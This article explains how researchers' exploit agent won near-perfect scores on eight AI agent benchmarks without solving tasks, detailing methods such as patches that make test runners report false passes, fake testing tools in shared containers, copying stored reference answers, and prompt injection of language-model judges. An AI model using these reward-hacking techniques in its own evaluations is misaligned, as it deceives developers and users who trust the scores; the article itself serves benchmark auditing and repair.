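# The eight AI agent benchmarks that UC Berkeley researchers broke in April 2026, and how far each score was inflated

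## What did the Berkeley team test, and what were the results?

In April 2026, five researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published results on eight agent benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for AI agents with automatic scoring. An agent is an AI model that works in steps with tools such as a terminal, a browser or a desktop, choosing each step based on the result of the last. The researchers wrote a program that made no attempt at the tasks but still got full or nearly full marks on seven of the benchmarks and 73% on the other. Companies quote benchmark scores in press releases, investors use them to justify valuations, and engineers use them to choose models.

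### One task from set-up to score

Every agent benchmark comes with a harness, the software that sets up each task, runs the agent and collects the score. The harness includes a scorer, which determines whether a task counts as solved. The scorer often checks the agent's output against a stored correct answer or solution, called the reference answer.

Two of the eight benchmarks are based on *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which takes its tasks from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss its faults. Each task begins with an issue, which is a user's bug report or feature request, that the project's developers had already dealt with. The developers had also changed the project's tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. Jimenez and colleagues ran those tests before and after the developers'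 fix, and kept an issue only if at least one test went from failing to passing.

To run the task, the harness restores the code as it stood before the fix and gives it to the agent with the text of the issue. The average issue is 195 words long and the average project has 438,000 lines, while the developers' own fixes changed about 33 lines, so much of the job is finding the right place to edit. The agent returns a patch, which is a file listing the lines to change. The harness applies it and runs the tests that a good fix should turn from failing to passing, along with others (a median of 51) that check whether the patch broke anything that used to work. If every test passes, the scorer counts the task as solved without anyone reading the patch. The benchmark's score is the percentage of tasks solved.

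The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that human reviewers checked. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduces Scale AI's benchmark of that name, which follows the same pattern with larger tasks. Its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files.

The other benchmarks follow roughly the same steps and differ mostly in the scorer. In *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the harness starts a virtual machine (a simulated computer) from a saved state, opens the files and programs the task needs, and passes the agent's mouse and keyboard actions to it. At the end, the harness copies files and settings out of the machine and runs a script written for that task. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) consists of questions with a single short answer, such as how many patients a certain clinical trial enrolled, and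 its scorer looks for a near-exact match with the stored answer, in this case "90". *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares text where the answer has a standard form, and uses a language-model judge (a language model that does some or all of the scoring) where a correct answer could take many forms. For tasks that change something on a website, a small program inspects the site afterwards, for example to check whether an order exists.

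All these designs depend on isolating the scorer and its data so that the agent cannot read or change them. A passed test is evidence that a patch works only if the patch could not alter the test's result.

### The eight scores

PhD student Hao Wang led the study, working with Qiuyang Mang, Alvin Cheung, Koushik Sen and Dawn Song (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*). The study was public by 11 April, when hrbrmstr (2026) commented on it in *Stop trusting LLM benchmarks*. Buntz's report followed on 22 April. The team used an exploit agent, a program that tries to get a high score without doing the task. The table shows its scores, with the task counts that circulated alongside the April results.

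| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Scorer | April score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported issues in Python projects | 500 | The project's tests | 100% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Larger software changes across several files | 731 | Human-reviewed tests | 100% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work, from compiling code to training models | 89 | A test suite for each task | 100% |
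| FieldWorkArena | Finding hazards and rule violations in factory, warehouse and shop footage | 890 | By design, a language-model judge with a numerical score | 100% |
| CAR-bench | Reliability of an in-car assistant | 254 public tasks; the score covers one of three kinds | Combined checks of state, tool use, policy and ending | 100% |
| WebArena | Errands on working copies of websites | 812 | Text matching, a language-model judge and checks of the sites | roughly 100% |
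| GAIA | Research questions with short answers | 165 | Near-exact text match | about 98% |
| OSWorld | Everyday work in desktop applications | 369 | A script for each task | 73% |

Buntz puts six benchmarks at 100% in his headline, but he specifies in the text that five reached 100% and a sixth, WebArena, reached "roughly 100". If WebArena's figure was rounded to the nearest whole percent, at most four of its 812 tasks failed, so the difference is small.

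The list of benchmarks, their scores and most of the task counts come from a newsletter article, *Every Major Agent Benchmark Just Got Hacked*. The task counts mostly match the benchmarks' own papers, and those for WebArena and OSWorld match exactly. The 731 tasks of SWE-bench Pro are its public part; Deng and colleagues hold back another 858 problems for later checks and 276 from private companies' code. *FieldWorkArena* (Takahashi, Moteki and colleagues, 2025) lists 886 tasks, which differs from the newsletter's count by four. Mialon and colleagues released 166 GAIA questions with answers, a difference of one. Neither difference is large enough to change a score noticeably. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) also describes version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench as having 89 tasks.

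The newsletter's 100% on CAR-bench covers only the hallucination tasks, so it is a weaker result than the other four scores of 100%, which cover whole task sets. In *CAR-bench*, Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026) set out to measure whether an agent behaves consistently and knows its limits. *Policy as Code* (2026) puts the number of public tasks at 254, and *TRACE* (2026) describes three kinds. Base tasks are ordinary requests from a simulated driver. Disambiguation tasks contain an ambiguity that the agent should resolve itself if it can, and ask about if it can't. Hallucination tasks remove a tool, a setting or a result that the request needs, and the agent has to admit this instead of making something up. According to *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), success requires the right final state, the right tool use, compliance with the car's policies and a proper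 ending, all together.

The exploit agent scored higher than people on GAIA, WebArena and OSWorld, though only slightly higher on OSWorld. People answered 92% of GAIA's questions correctly and completed 78% of WebArena's tasks and about 72% of OSWorld's. For FieldWorkArena, Takahashi and colleagues tested people on a random sample of the perception tasks, which involve identifying what an image, video or document shows, and found an average score of 0.74 out of 1.

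### Marks without work, and how this differs from contamination

"Without solving a task" means slightly different things on different benchmarks. On SWE-bench, the exploit agent gets credit for resolving an issue while the bug is still in the code. On a question-answering benchmark, the agent may submit a correct answer without finding the page, reading it and adding up the figures. The usual name for both is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task.

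The exploit agent did none of the work, so it should have scored zero, and its entire April score on each benchmark is inflation. Those scores measure how much credit the harness gives for no work. A real model with 60% on SWE-bench Verified may have earned every point, and the April scores can't be used to determine whether it did.

Buntz distinguishes what the Berkeley team studied from contamination, a more familiar worry about benchmarks, in which a model has seen the tasks and their answers in training. Developers train models on public code and web pages, so a benchmark made from them may measure memory instead of skill. On SWE-bench, a model that has memorised the developers' fix will submit a patch that repairs the bug. Its score exaggerates how well it would handle an unfamiliar bug, but the scorer is right to pass the patch, whereas the exploit agent passes without repairing the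 bug.

Measures against contamination do little to prevent these exploits, because they limit what a model can have learned before the run but don't change the scorer. The exploit agent still scored 100% on SWE-bench Pro, which Deng and colleagues designed to resist contamination. For the public tasks, they chose only projects under licences that they expected to keep the code out of commercial training data, and for another part they bought code from start-ups. Mialon and colleagues withheld the answers to 300 of GAIA's 466 questions, and wrote questions whose answers should not appear in plain text online.

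The two problems can overlap. NIST, the US standards agency, also uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent finds the answers during the evaluation itself, perhaps on a site that hosts the benchmark. This can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model and so could not have leaked into its training data. An exploit agent that copies a reference answer during a run counts as both solution contamination and reward hacking.

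### The May paper

The most detailed account of the flaws is *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which the group released in May with Hanchen Li as a sixth author. The paper presents BenchJack, an automated audit that uses a coding agent to examine a benchmark's software in three stages. The coding agent first maps how the harness scores a task and where the tested agent's output enters the scorer. It then searches for flaws, and finally builds and runs an exploit. The main result for each benchmark is a hack rate, the share of its tasks marked as solved for the exploit agent.

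The audit covered ten benchmarks. Five belong to the April eight: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, WebArena and OSWorld. The other five are FrontierSWE, MLE-bench, SkillsBench, NetArena and AgentBench. The audit left out the remaining three of the April eight, GAIA, FieldWorkArena and CAR-bench, though the auditing agent's instructions cite known flaws in the last two as examples. BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws and near-perfect hack rates on every benchmark except AgentBench, where the exploit worked on 300 of 903 tasks.

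For the five shared benchmarks, the paper documents flaws that are enough for a perfect or near-perfect score, but the April exploits may have used different flaws. On OSWorld they almost certainly differed, because the May audit reached all 369 tasks and the April study reached only 73%. It is unclear why the paper's overview lists 89 tasks for Terminal-Bench while its appendix reports a hack rate of 241 out of 241.

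A hack rate means little if the auditor can rewrite the scorer first, so Wang and colleagues limited what an exploit could do. It had to start the benchmark through its official entry point. It could not change the benchmark's software before the evaluation began or rely on a configuration mistake by the person running the benchmark. If a benchmark supplied a working agent program, the audit had to use that program and replace only its language model, with a stand-in that sent prepared replies. Above all, the exploit could use only information that a model would see during a run and actions that a model could take.

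These conditions make the results far more relevant to real evaluations than an outside attack would be, but they were not enforced perfectly. The instructions forbade downloading files to cheat, and the coding agent was supposed to check the finished exploit for violations. Yet the exploit for MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, depended on downloading the public data from which the hidden answers could be rebuilt.

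From earlier incidents of reward hacking the team had drawn up eight classes of flaw, which guided the search:

- Isolation failure: the agent and the scorer share an environment, so changes that the agent makes can affect the scoring.
- Answers shipped with the test: the agent can reach the reference answer from where it runs.
- Remote code execution: the scorer runs text from the agent as if it were part of the scorer's own program.
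- Prompt injection of the judge: the agent's output reaches a language-model judge without proper separation from the judge's instructions, and can steer the verdict.
- Weak string matching: the comparison with the reference answer is so loose that wrong or padded answers pass.
- Gaps in the evaluation logic: the scorer skips a check, or tests something easier than the task.
- Trusting untrusted output: the scorer accepts test results, files or other signals that the agent could have influenced.
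- Excessive permissions: the agent has powers that the task does not require, such as full administrator rights or open internet access.

Isolation failure and trust in untrusted output were the most common major flaws, meaning those that made nearly a whole benchmark exploitable at once. Exploiting them requires no knowledge of the individual task, so the same exploit works on every task. Gaps in the evaluation logic were also common, but each tended to affect few tasks. Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark alone and mainly make the other flaws easier to exploit.

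The classes also overlap. Wang and colleagues classify SWE-bench Verified as a case of trust in untrusted output in their overview, but use it as their example of isolation failure in an appendix. Both labels fit, because its scorer relies on test results from an environment that the agent's patch can change.

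## Why did SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench give full marks?

All three benchmarks run their tests inside a container (an isolated software environment with its own files and programs) that the agent can alter. Their scorers then accept the results without checking what produced them. Because the flaw lies outside the tests, adding more tests or choosing them more carefully would not fix it.

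In the May paper, Wang and colleagues confirmed that their exploits passed all 500 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, all 731 on SWE-bench Pro and all 241 on Terminal-Bench without solving any of them.

### SWE-bench Verified

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that nearly half of the benchmark's 500 tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites. Three people independently judged whether each candidate task had a clear issue, suitable tests and a solvable problem, and more than two-thirds of the candidates were removed. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code could finish 39% of the remaining tasks in under 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour.

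The tests that decide whether a patch passes form two sets, and the benchmark keeps both from the agent:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code, and should pass once the patch is in place.
- Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code, and should continue to pass.

Both sets are needed. A patch that changed nothing would pass every pass-to-pass test, and a patch that fixed the bug but broke another feature could pass every fail-to-pass test. In the original SWE-bench, the average task has about 121 tests, of which about 9 are fail-to-pass.

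Jimenez and colleagues illustrate a legitimate pass with a task from the original SWE-bench involving Sphinx, a program that generates software documentation. A user had reported that Sphinx formatted a section called "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. The developers changed the responsible function so that, when the setting is on, it treats this section like the ordinary list of parameters. With their patch, the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still pass, so the scorer counts the task as solved.

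SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for such tasks, found the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. One of the tests produces documentation with the setting off and compares it with the correct text. SWE-Llama's patch failed that test and therefore the task, so the tests were good enough to separate a correct fix from a nearly correct one.

Tests can show whether a patch works only if the test runner reports their results accurately, and on SWE-bench Verified a patch could control the test runner. The harness applies the patch and runs the tests in the same container. It restores the test files that the developers had changed, so a patch can't rewrite those tests, but it doesn't remove other files that the patch adds, including files that affect how the test runner behaves.

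Wang and colleagues exploited this with just nine lines of code. Their patch left the bug unfixed and made the test program report every test as passed. The same patch worked for all 500 tasks.

The scorer had no other evidence to check the report against. It read a text log from the container and counted any line that looked like a passed test, no matter which program had printed it. Markers in the log showed where the results began and ended, but they were also ordinary text, so a patch could make the container print them. If the scorer found no results between the markers, it searched the entire log.

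Keeping the tests secret from the agent doesn't prevent this, because the exploit doesn't depend on what the tests check. Human review didn't prevent it either, because the reviewers judged whether the tests suited the issue, and even a suitable test is useless if the patch controls the test's reported result.

The containers are meant to make results repeatable, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains. Each patch runs against the same version of the project with the same supporting software, so a second run should give the same result as the first. That is useful for comparing models, but it also makes false results repeatable, so running the evaluation again would not expose the exploit.

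### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro's tasks to be harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, more clearly described, and less likely to have appeared in models' training data.

To make the tasks in SWE-bench Pro harder, Deng and colleagues required each one to involve changing at least 10 lines of code. They had counted 161 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that needed only one or two changed lines. The 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro come from 11 projects written in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. No project supplies more than about 100 tasks, so none can dominate the benchmark as Django dominates SWE-bench Verified.

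The larger the change, the more likely an agent is to write working code that fails the tests, perhaps only because it gave a function a different name. SWE-bench Pro therefore clarifies each issue with a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names the tests use.

One task is to add Google Books as a backup source of book information for Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to give every published book its own web page. One requirement is that if Google Books returns more than one match for an ISBN, the software must log a warning and skip the book. In one comparison, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of tasks with such added details and 8.4% without them, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% with them and 8.2% without.

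SWE-bench Pro, like SWE-bench Verified, requires a patch to pass both sets of tests. Deng and colleagues ran the tests several times on the reference solutions and dropped any task with inconsistent results. People then reviewed the tests and removed any that were too broad or irrelevant to the description.

Nearly all this work on the tests keeps correct solutions from failing. Deng and colleagues list the reliance on tests as a limitation of SWE-bench Pro because a correct solution may not pass the tests that the original developers wrote. The exploit depends on the opposite error, in which a useless patch passes. None of the improvements prevented a patch from interfering with the tests, so SWE-bench Pro inherited this weakness from SWE-bench.

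Its scoring was even more exposed in one respect, because the container held part of the scorer as well as the tests. This part was a small program that turned the printed test output into a list of results. The patch could replace the program when the tests started, and the scorer then accepted the replacement's list. For the JavaScript projects, the patch didn't need to replace anything, because the original program accepted ready-made results if they appeared in the output.

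The last step was also too lenient. The scorer checked that all the required tests were on the list of passed tests, but ignored any others there. An exploit could therefore list every test name it could find as passed, without having to identify the required ones.

The mix of programming languages in SWE-bench Pro made a small difference, because Wang and colleagues needed a separate version of the exploit for each family of languages, whereas one patch had been enough for SWE-bench Verified. The difficulty of the tasks didn't matter, because the exploit didn't have to find the right files or write a working solution. It passed all the public tasks, while the best model in the results Deng and colleagues published in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 43.6% of them.

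### Terminal-Bench

Students and researchers write Terminal-Bench's tasks by hand rather than taking them from old bug reports. The first version, released in May 2025, had 80 tasks. Each task consists of an instruction, a container to work in, a reference solution and a set of tests.

Terminal-Bench's launch announcement describes a task in which the agent has to fit two known peaks in a Raman spectrum, a record of light intensity that scientists use to study materials. The file gives the positions as wavelengths instead of the usual wavenumbers, so the agent has to notice this and convert them. Terminus, the project's own simple agent, missed the difference, so it looked for the peaks in the wrong places and returned impossible values, such as negative heights. An honest solution converts the units, fits the peaks and leaves the correct values for the tests to check.

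The agent submits the container itself, in whatever state it left it. A patch can describe changes to a project's code, but many command-line tasks have other results, such as installed software or a working server. After the agent finishes, the harness copies the tests into the container and runs them there. If they all pass, the task counts as solved.

Testing in the same container is practical for tasks such as setting up a server, because the easiest check is to send the server a request while it is running. Harbor, the software that now runs Terminal-Bench, also offers a separate container for scoring, but that container can check only the files that the harness copies into it, not programs still running in the original one.

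The arrangement is risky because the agent has administrator rights while it works, so it can change almost anything in the container. Adding the tests afterwards stops the agent from reading them in advance, but the agent can still change the tools the tests will use.

The Terminal-Bench instructions for task writers increase this dependence. Contributors are supposed to leave the testing software out of the container at first and have the test script install it at the end. The script has to install it with tools that were already there while the agent was working, and does so without checking that they are genuine. In Wang and colleagues' exploit, the agent supplied a fake version of the program that reported the results. One version of the exploit was enough for all 241 tasks.

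A logic error in the older harness also let a run with no tests earn full credit. The harness counted a task as solved if every test result it found was a pass, a condition that is true when there are no results.

Harbor replaced that harness in November 2025, when *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) announced it along with a new set of tasks. The old harness determined the result from the text that the tests printed. Under Harbor, each task's test script writes a numerical score to a file, which Harbor reads. According to Harbor's documentation, the change was meant to separate each task's logic from the harness's. The change didn't solve the security problem, because the script writes the file inside the container.

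*Occamy-1.0*, a September 2026 report on an open AI model, describes Terminal-Bench 2.1 as giving each task an isolated container and running the tests in that same container after the agent has finished. The word "isolated" is correct but can easily mislead, because the container isolates the agent from the rest of the computer but not from the scorer. The report came out five months after the April study.

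### Why the May paper gives both 89 and 241 tasks

Wang and colleagues give two task counts for Terminal-Bench without explaining why they differ. Based on other sources, the 89 tasks in the paper's overview are probably those of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the 241 in its appendix are probably the project's larger collection of older tasks.

No official release of Terminal-Bench has 241 tasks. Its *Benchmarks* page lists 80 for version 1.0 and 89 for version 2.0. Version 2.1, an improved edition of 2.0, also has 89. But the project kept collecting tasks between releases. At launch, it planned to add several hundred, and its older *Dataset Registry* page shows a development version with 117 tasks when the released set still had 80.

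The number 241 appears in the documentation of ElizaOS, an open-source project for building AI agents. Its developers copied Terminal-Bench's folder of original tasks and counted 241 tasks in it. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 have at most 169 tasks between them, so at least 72 of the 241 belonged to neither.

The task names also suggest this. The May paper's appendix mentions tasks called "countdown-game" and "cross-entropy-method", but neither is among the 89 tasks of version 2.0 in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026).

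The May result was a perfect hack rate on the old collection, so it does not directly measure version 2.0, the version that companies were using by 2026. Merrill and Shaw had replaced the older tasks partly because they were unhappy with how well people had checked them. One task, for instance, involved downloading a video from YouTube, and a solution that worked one day could fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots.

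The description of the exploit does not settle which version was tested, because it mentions both the old harness's method of reading printed results and the score file that Harbor uses. The better evidence for version 2.0 is that the April score of 100% circulated with a count of 89 tasks, and that the newer versions still run their tests in the agent's container. The discrepancy affects which tasks the May audit covered, but there is little reason to think version 2.0 was any safer.

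Terminal-Bench has since moved on again. The first release of Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 tasks, and the best models solve about 34% of them.

### Why one flaw was enough for 100%

Most of the flaws that Wang and colleagues found affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. A flaw in the shared harness lets an exploit agent pass every task at once. A flaw in one task can add only 0.2 percentage points to the hack rate on SWE-bench Verified, 0.14 on SWE-bench Pro and 1.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks. To reach 100% through single-task flaws, the agent would need to find and exploit one in every task.

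Terminal-Bench had flaws of both kinds. In the older collection, three tasks left the reference solution where the agent could find it, and the tests for two others ran text from the agent as part of their own code. An exploit that used only these five flaws would have passed about 2% of the 241 tasks, but the flaw in the shared container was enough to pass them all.

SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench gave full marks because each benchmark passes all its results through a single weak point, even though its tasks are far more varied than AgentBench's database questions. AgentBench has five types of task with different scoring. The May audit's exploit used a flaw in the scorer for database tasks, so it passed only those, which make up a third of the benchmark.

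A flaw that affects every task can still produce a score below 100% if something unrelated goes wrong. On SkillsBench, where the agent and the scorer also share a container, the exploit passed 79 of 88 tasks. The other nine failed because of a problem loading their containers, so they aren't evidence of stronger scoring.

For the same reason, the number of flaws in a benchmark doesn't reliably indicate how much an exploit agent can score. A single flaw in the harness can give the agent full marks, while dozens of flaws in individual tasks may add only a few points. Fixing individual tasks also doesn't help while the shared flaw remains. If all five of those Terminal-Bench tasks had been repaired but the container left unchanged, the exploit would still have passed 241 out of 241.

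## Why did WebArena, FieldWorkArena and CAR-bench give full marks?

These three benchmarks score answers, web pages and conversations instead of code, so they have no test runner for a patch to take over. In WebArena, the agent could open the reference answers. FieldWorkArena's check ignored what the agent wrote, and in CAR-bench the agent's words could influence a language-model judge. The evidence is strongest for WebArena, the only one of the three that Wang and colleagues tested again for the May paper. Their exploit passed all 812 tasks.

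### WebArena

Zhou and colleagues built working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and the management pages of an online store. They filled the copies with data from real sites and added tools such as a map, a calculator and English Wikipedia. Testers run everything on their own computers and can reset it to the same starting state, so changes to live websites can't affect the results. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates filled in with different names and details.

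Some tasks ask a question, some ask the agent to find a page, and others ask it to change something on a site. To say when a user last bought shampoo, for example, an agent has to go through the purchase history and open individual orders until it finds the latest one. WebArena has five main ways of checking the result:

| Check | Example task | What should pass |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Name the customer with the most cancellations | "Samantha Jones" |
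| Required text | Find the customer who has a certain phone number | Any answer with the right name and email address |
| Language-model judge | Compare the walking and driving times between two places | Any wording that gives 2h58min for walking and 21min for driving |
| Final address | Open the code changes waiting for my review | The address of the right page |
| Page content | Ask a forum whether I need a car in New York | A post in the right forum that includes "a car in NYC" |

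The judge, a version of GPT-4, has to accept both "2:58" and "2 hours 58 minutes" and check that the agent hasn't swapped the two times.

A judge also helps to score impossible tasks, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't publish. The agent should report that it can't do these. Zhou and colleagues' success rates for possible, impossible and all tasks imply that about 36 of the 812 are impossible.

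All these checks compare the result with an answer, an address or words that should appear on a page. WebArena's harness stored this information on the computer that ran the agent's browser and didn't restrict the browser to the test websites, so the agent could open the record for its task like any other web page.

On the shampoo task, an exploit agent could read the date in the record and submit it without looking at any orders. The scorer would compare it with the stored date and find a match. Stricter matching wouldn't help, because the answer is correct.

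The matching was also too loose. The required-text check passes any answer that contains the right words, whatever else it says. Zhou and colleagues meant the exact-text check to accept only identical answers, but Wang and colleagues found that in many cases the software also accepted longer answers that contained the right one. An agent could list hundreds of possible answers to a short question and pass if one was right. This worked even if the agent couldn't see the reference answers, and it still worked on some tasks after the May paper's patches.

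### Would an ordinary agent also pass all 812 tasks?

The May result is open to an important doubt because the auditors' program, which replaced the agent's model, controlled both the agent's actions and the judge's verdicts. WebArena's harness used the same connection for the agent's model and the judge, so the program also received the questions meant for the judge. It replied that the agent's answers were correct.

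An ordinary agent can't answer for the judge. It submits its own answer, and a separate model decides whether to accept it. The audit's own rules also didn't allow answering for the judge. The perfect hack rate therefore doesn't show that an ordinary agent would have passed the judged tasks.

The agent probably would have passed most of them anyway, because it could read the reference answer and submit it word for word. Zhou and colleagues found that the judge was nearly perfect at recognising answers with the same meaning, and an identical answer should be the easiest case. An exploit agent that failed all 36 or so impossible tasks but passed everything else would still score about 96%.

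The agent could also have tried to influence the judge directly, because WebArena inserted the agent's answer into the judge's instructions without marking where the answer began and ended. Wang and colleagues describe the same weakness in CAR-bench. Influencing the judge was unnecessary in the May run because the stand-in was already supplying the verdicts.

The page-content tasks raise a similar doubt. The exploit used a stand-in website that displayed whatever words the scorer checked for, and the scorer accepted it as genuine. Wang and colleagues don't explain how an agent with only a browser would provide such a site. The agent could instead use the leaked record to learn which words to put on the real copy of the website, but then it would be doing at least part of the task. To get credit for a forum post, for example, it would have to post something in the right forum.

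The result is most certain for the 335 tasks (41% of the benchmark) that are scored only on the text of the answer. Wang and colleagues say these tasks check for exact or required text, so a copied answer should be enough. A few may involve the judge, because Zhou and colleagues count it as a third way of comparing text. The address checks are also easy to pass, with or without cheating, once the agent knows the address. Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the remaining 477 tasks depend on a judge or on page content.

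The reporting on the April study doesn't explain how its exploit agent reached roughly 100% on WebArena. The agent may have had the same control over the judge or used another flaw. The May paper mentions another possibility, that WebArena's scorer sometimes ran text from a web page as part of its own program.

### FieldWorkArena

Fujitsu and Carnegie Mellon University developed FieldWorkArena to test whether agents can help supervise physical work. Of its 886 tasks, 446 take place in shops, 264 in a warehouse and 176 in a factory. The factory and warehouse videos show real workers with blurred faces, and the shop videos use actors as staff and customers.

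In one task, the agent counts how many times a moving forklift came within two metres of a worker. In another, it checks whether anyone in a picture is missing a safety vest, and may need to consult a manual to find out what the rules require. The agent also has to file a report on each violation in the longer tasks.

Takahashi and colleagues designed a scoring method that can give partial credit. A language-model judge receives the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer. It gives a correctness score, S_c, of 1 if the answer is at least partly correct and 0 if it is wrong. A numerical score, S_n, measures how close the agent came to the right figure. The final score is a weighted average:

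S = αS_c + (1 − α)S_n

In their experiments α was 0.5, so the two parts counted equally. For distances, S_n falls steadily from 1 for a perfect estimate to 0 for an error of 50%. If the true distance is 2 metres and the agent answers 2.5, the error is 25% and S_n is 0.5. If the judge rates the answer partly correct, the final score is 0.75.

The check that Wang and colleagues describe is far simpler. It gave full marks if the agent had sent the last message in the conversation, and never compared that message with the reference answer. A wrong number, a refusal or a greeting would all pass. An exploit agent could get 100% without opening any images or videos.

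This check almost certainly didn't produce the scores that Takahashi and colleagues at Fujitsu published. They describe scoring as a separate step after the run, in which an evaluation program compares the agent's logs with the reference answers. They built the benchmark on BrowserGym, which tests web agents and determines success or failure while a task is running. A check that an answer has arrived would fit into that earlier stage.

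Their results also show that the models weren't scored with the simple check, which gives full marks for any reply. In one example, a model was asked whether some workers were wearing aprons and replied that it couldn't describe people in images. It scored 0, but the simple check would have given it full marks. The five models they tested averaged between 0.35 and 0.52 over the whole benchmark, whereas the simple check would have given any model that reliably replied a score close to 1.

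In the instructions provided with the software, Takahashi and colleagues tell users to run the tasks and then email their results folder to the organisers. Fujitsu (2025) links to a code repository as the benchmark's evaluation software, so a user might reasonably mistake a run's result for the official score.

The April score of 100% probably came from the check made during the run, although the reporting doesn't include this detail. If so, the April study showed that the software's immediate result is worthless as a measure of ability, but not that an agent could get full marks from the judge that scores the logs afterwards.

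Takahashi and colleagues found that this judge rarely rejected a correct answer but often accepted a wrong one. They had adapted it from WebArena's judge, which sometimes failed correct answers for being too wordy, and told the new judge to accept any answer that included the required information. They suggest having it check the items in a list one at a time. Until it does, even an honest agent's score may be too high, and an exploit agent might gain some marks by guessing.

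### CAR-bench

Kirmayr and colleagues, from BMW and Augsburg University, created a simulated car in which an agent can use 58 tools to control things like the navigation, the windows and the driver's email. A language model plays the driver. The agent must follow 19 policies, such as asking for confirmation before it sends an email.

In one task, the driver wants to change the destination to Paris and stop to charge when the battery reaches 20%. The navigation is already running, so a policy requires the agent to edit the current route instead of starting a new one. The agent has to look up the routes, estimate where the battery will reach 20%, find a charger there and add it to the journey.

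The January 2026 version had 100 base tasks, 90 hallucination tasks and 50 disambiguation tasks. The benchmark has grown slightly since then. The April score covers only the hallucination tasks, in which something the agent needs is missing, so it is probably based on about 90 tasks.

Base and disambiguation tasks have six checks, and the agent has to pass them all:

- The car ends up in the right state.
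- The agent makes no wrong changes along the way, even if it later corrects them.
- The agent looks up the information that the task requires.
- Its tool calls are valid.
- It follows the policies.
- The conversation ends properly.

Hallucination tasks use only the last three, because an impossible request has no correct final state. Code checks whether the tool calls are valid, and an agent that makes no calls passes automatically. Code checks 12 of the 19 policies, and a language-model judge checks the other seven. The simulated driver determines whether the conversation ended properly. The harness gives the driver a description of what is missing, and the driver reports whether the agent admitted the problem or made something up.

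A language model therefore determines one of the three checks entirely and another in part. Wang and colleagues report that CAR-bench put the agent's text into the judge's instructions without separating the two. A language model receives its instructions and the material it assesses as one continuous text, so it may follow a sentence in the material that looks like guidance for the judge. An agent that has broken a policy could include a note saying that it followed every policy, and the judge might accept this as part of its instructions. A program that checks whether the headlights are on doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't interpret what the agent writes.

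The base and disambiguation tasks are much better protected. According to *Policy as Code*, the harness runs the tools itself, so the agent can't just claim that a tool worked. The agent might persuade the judge that it followed the rules, but that wouldn't add a charging stop to the route. This may be why the April score of 100% covers only hallucination tasks.

Even there, an agent couldn't get full marks by influencing the policy judge alone, because the simulated driver also has to report that the agent admitted the limitation. The driver is another language model that reads the agent's messages, so an agent might be able to influence it in the same way. The May paper doesn't say whether the team tried this, and the reporting on the April study doesn't explain how the exploit agent passed the driver's check.

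An agent might more easily get credit on many hallucination tasks by telling every driver it couldn't help, though it would fail the base tasks. A tendency to give up helped GPT-4 on WebArena's impossible tasks. In early tests, it handled 78% of them correctly when Zhou and colleagues told it to stop if a task seemed impossible, compared with 44% without that instruction. With the instruction, it also wrongly gave up on more than half of the possible tasks.

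Kirmayr and colleagues checked the simulated driver's reliability only in runs that the agent failed. They had GPT-5 attempt the 90 hallucination tasks five times each, reviewed its failures by hand, and found that the driver had made mistakes in 22 of them. This review wouldn't have found any cases in which the driver wrongly passed the agent.

For comparison, GPT-5 had the best result on these tasks in January, solving 60% of them in all three of its scored attempts.

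### How the three failures differ

A person checking the exploit agent's work would find different evidence on each benchmark. On WebArena, a copied answer looks exactly like one the agent found honestly, so the person would need to check the trajectory to see that the agent opened the stored record instead of searching the website. On FieldWorkArena, the answer itself reveals the exploit, because the agent replies with a greeting when asked to count forklifts. On CAR-bench, the conversation might contain a message that makes sense only as an instruction to the judge.

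The failures also differ in how reliably an agent can exploit them. A copied answer will always pass a text comparison, and any reply will pass a check that looks only at the sender. A language model acting as judge is less predictable, because one model may follow a misleading note that another ignores. Wang and colleagues rate this kind of flaw among the less severe in their audit.

That makes the perfect score on CAR-bench the hardest of the three to explain. If that score depended on misleading a judge, the exploit agent had to succeed on every hallucination task. The May paper gives only a brief example of the flaw and no record of a run, so readers can't tell how much of the score came from influencing the judge and how much from tasks that an agent could pass by declining to help.

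## Why did GAIA stop near 98% and OSWorld at 73%?

GAIA and OSWorld were the only benchmarks on which the exploit agent clearly scored below 100% in April, but neither result is good evidence that the scoring was secure. The agent missed only three or four questions on GAIA, and the May audit later passed all of the roughly 100 OSWorld tasks it had missed.

### GAIA's questions and answers

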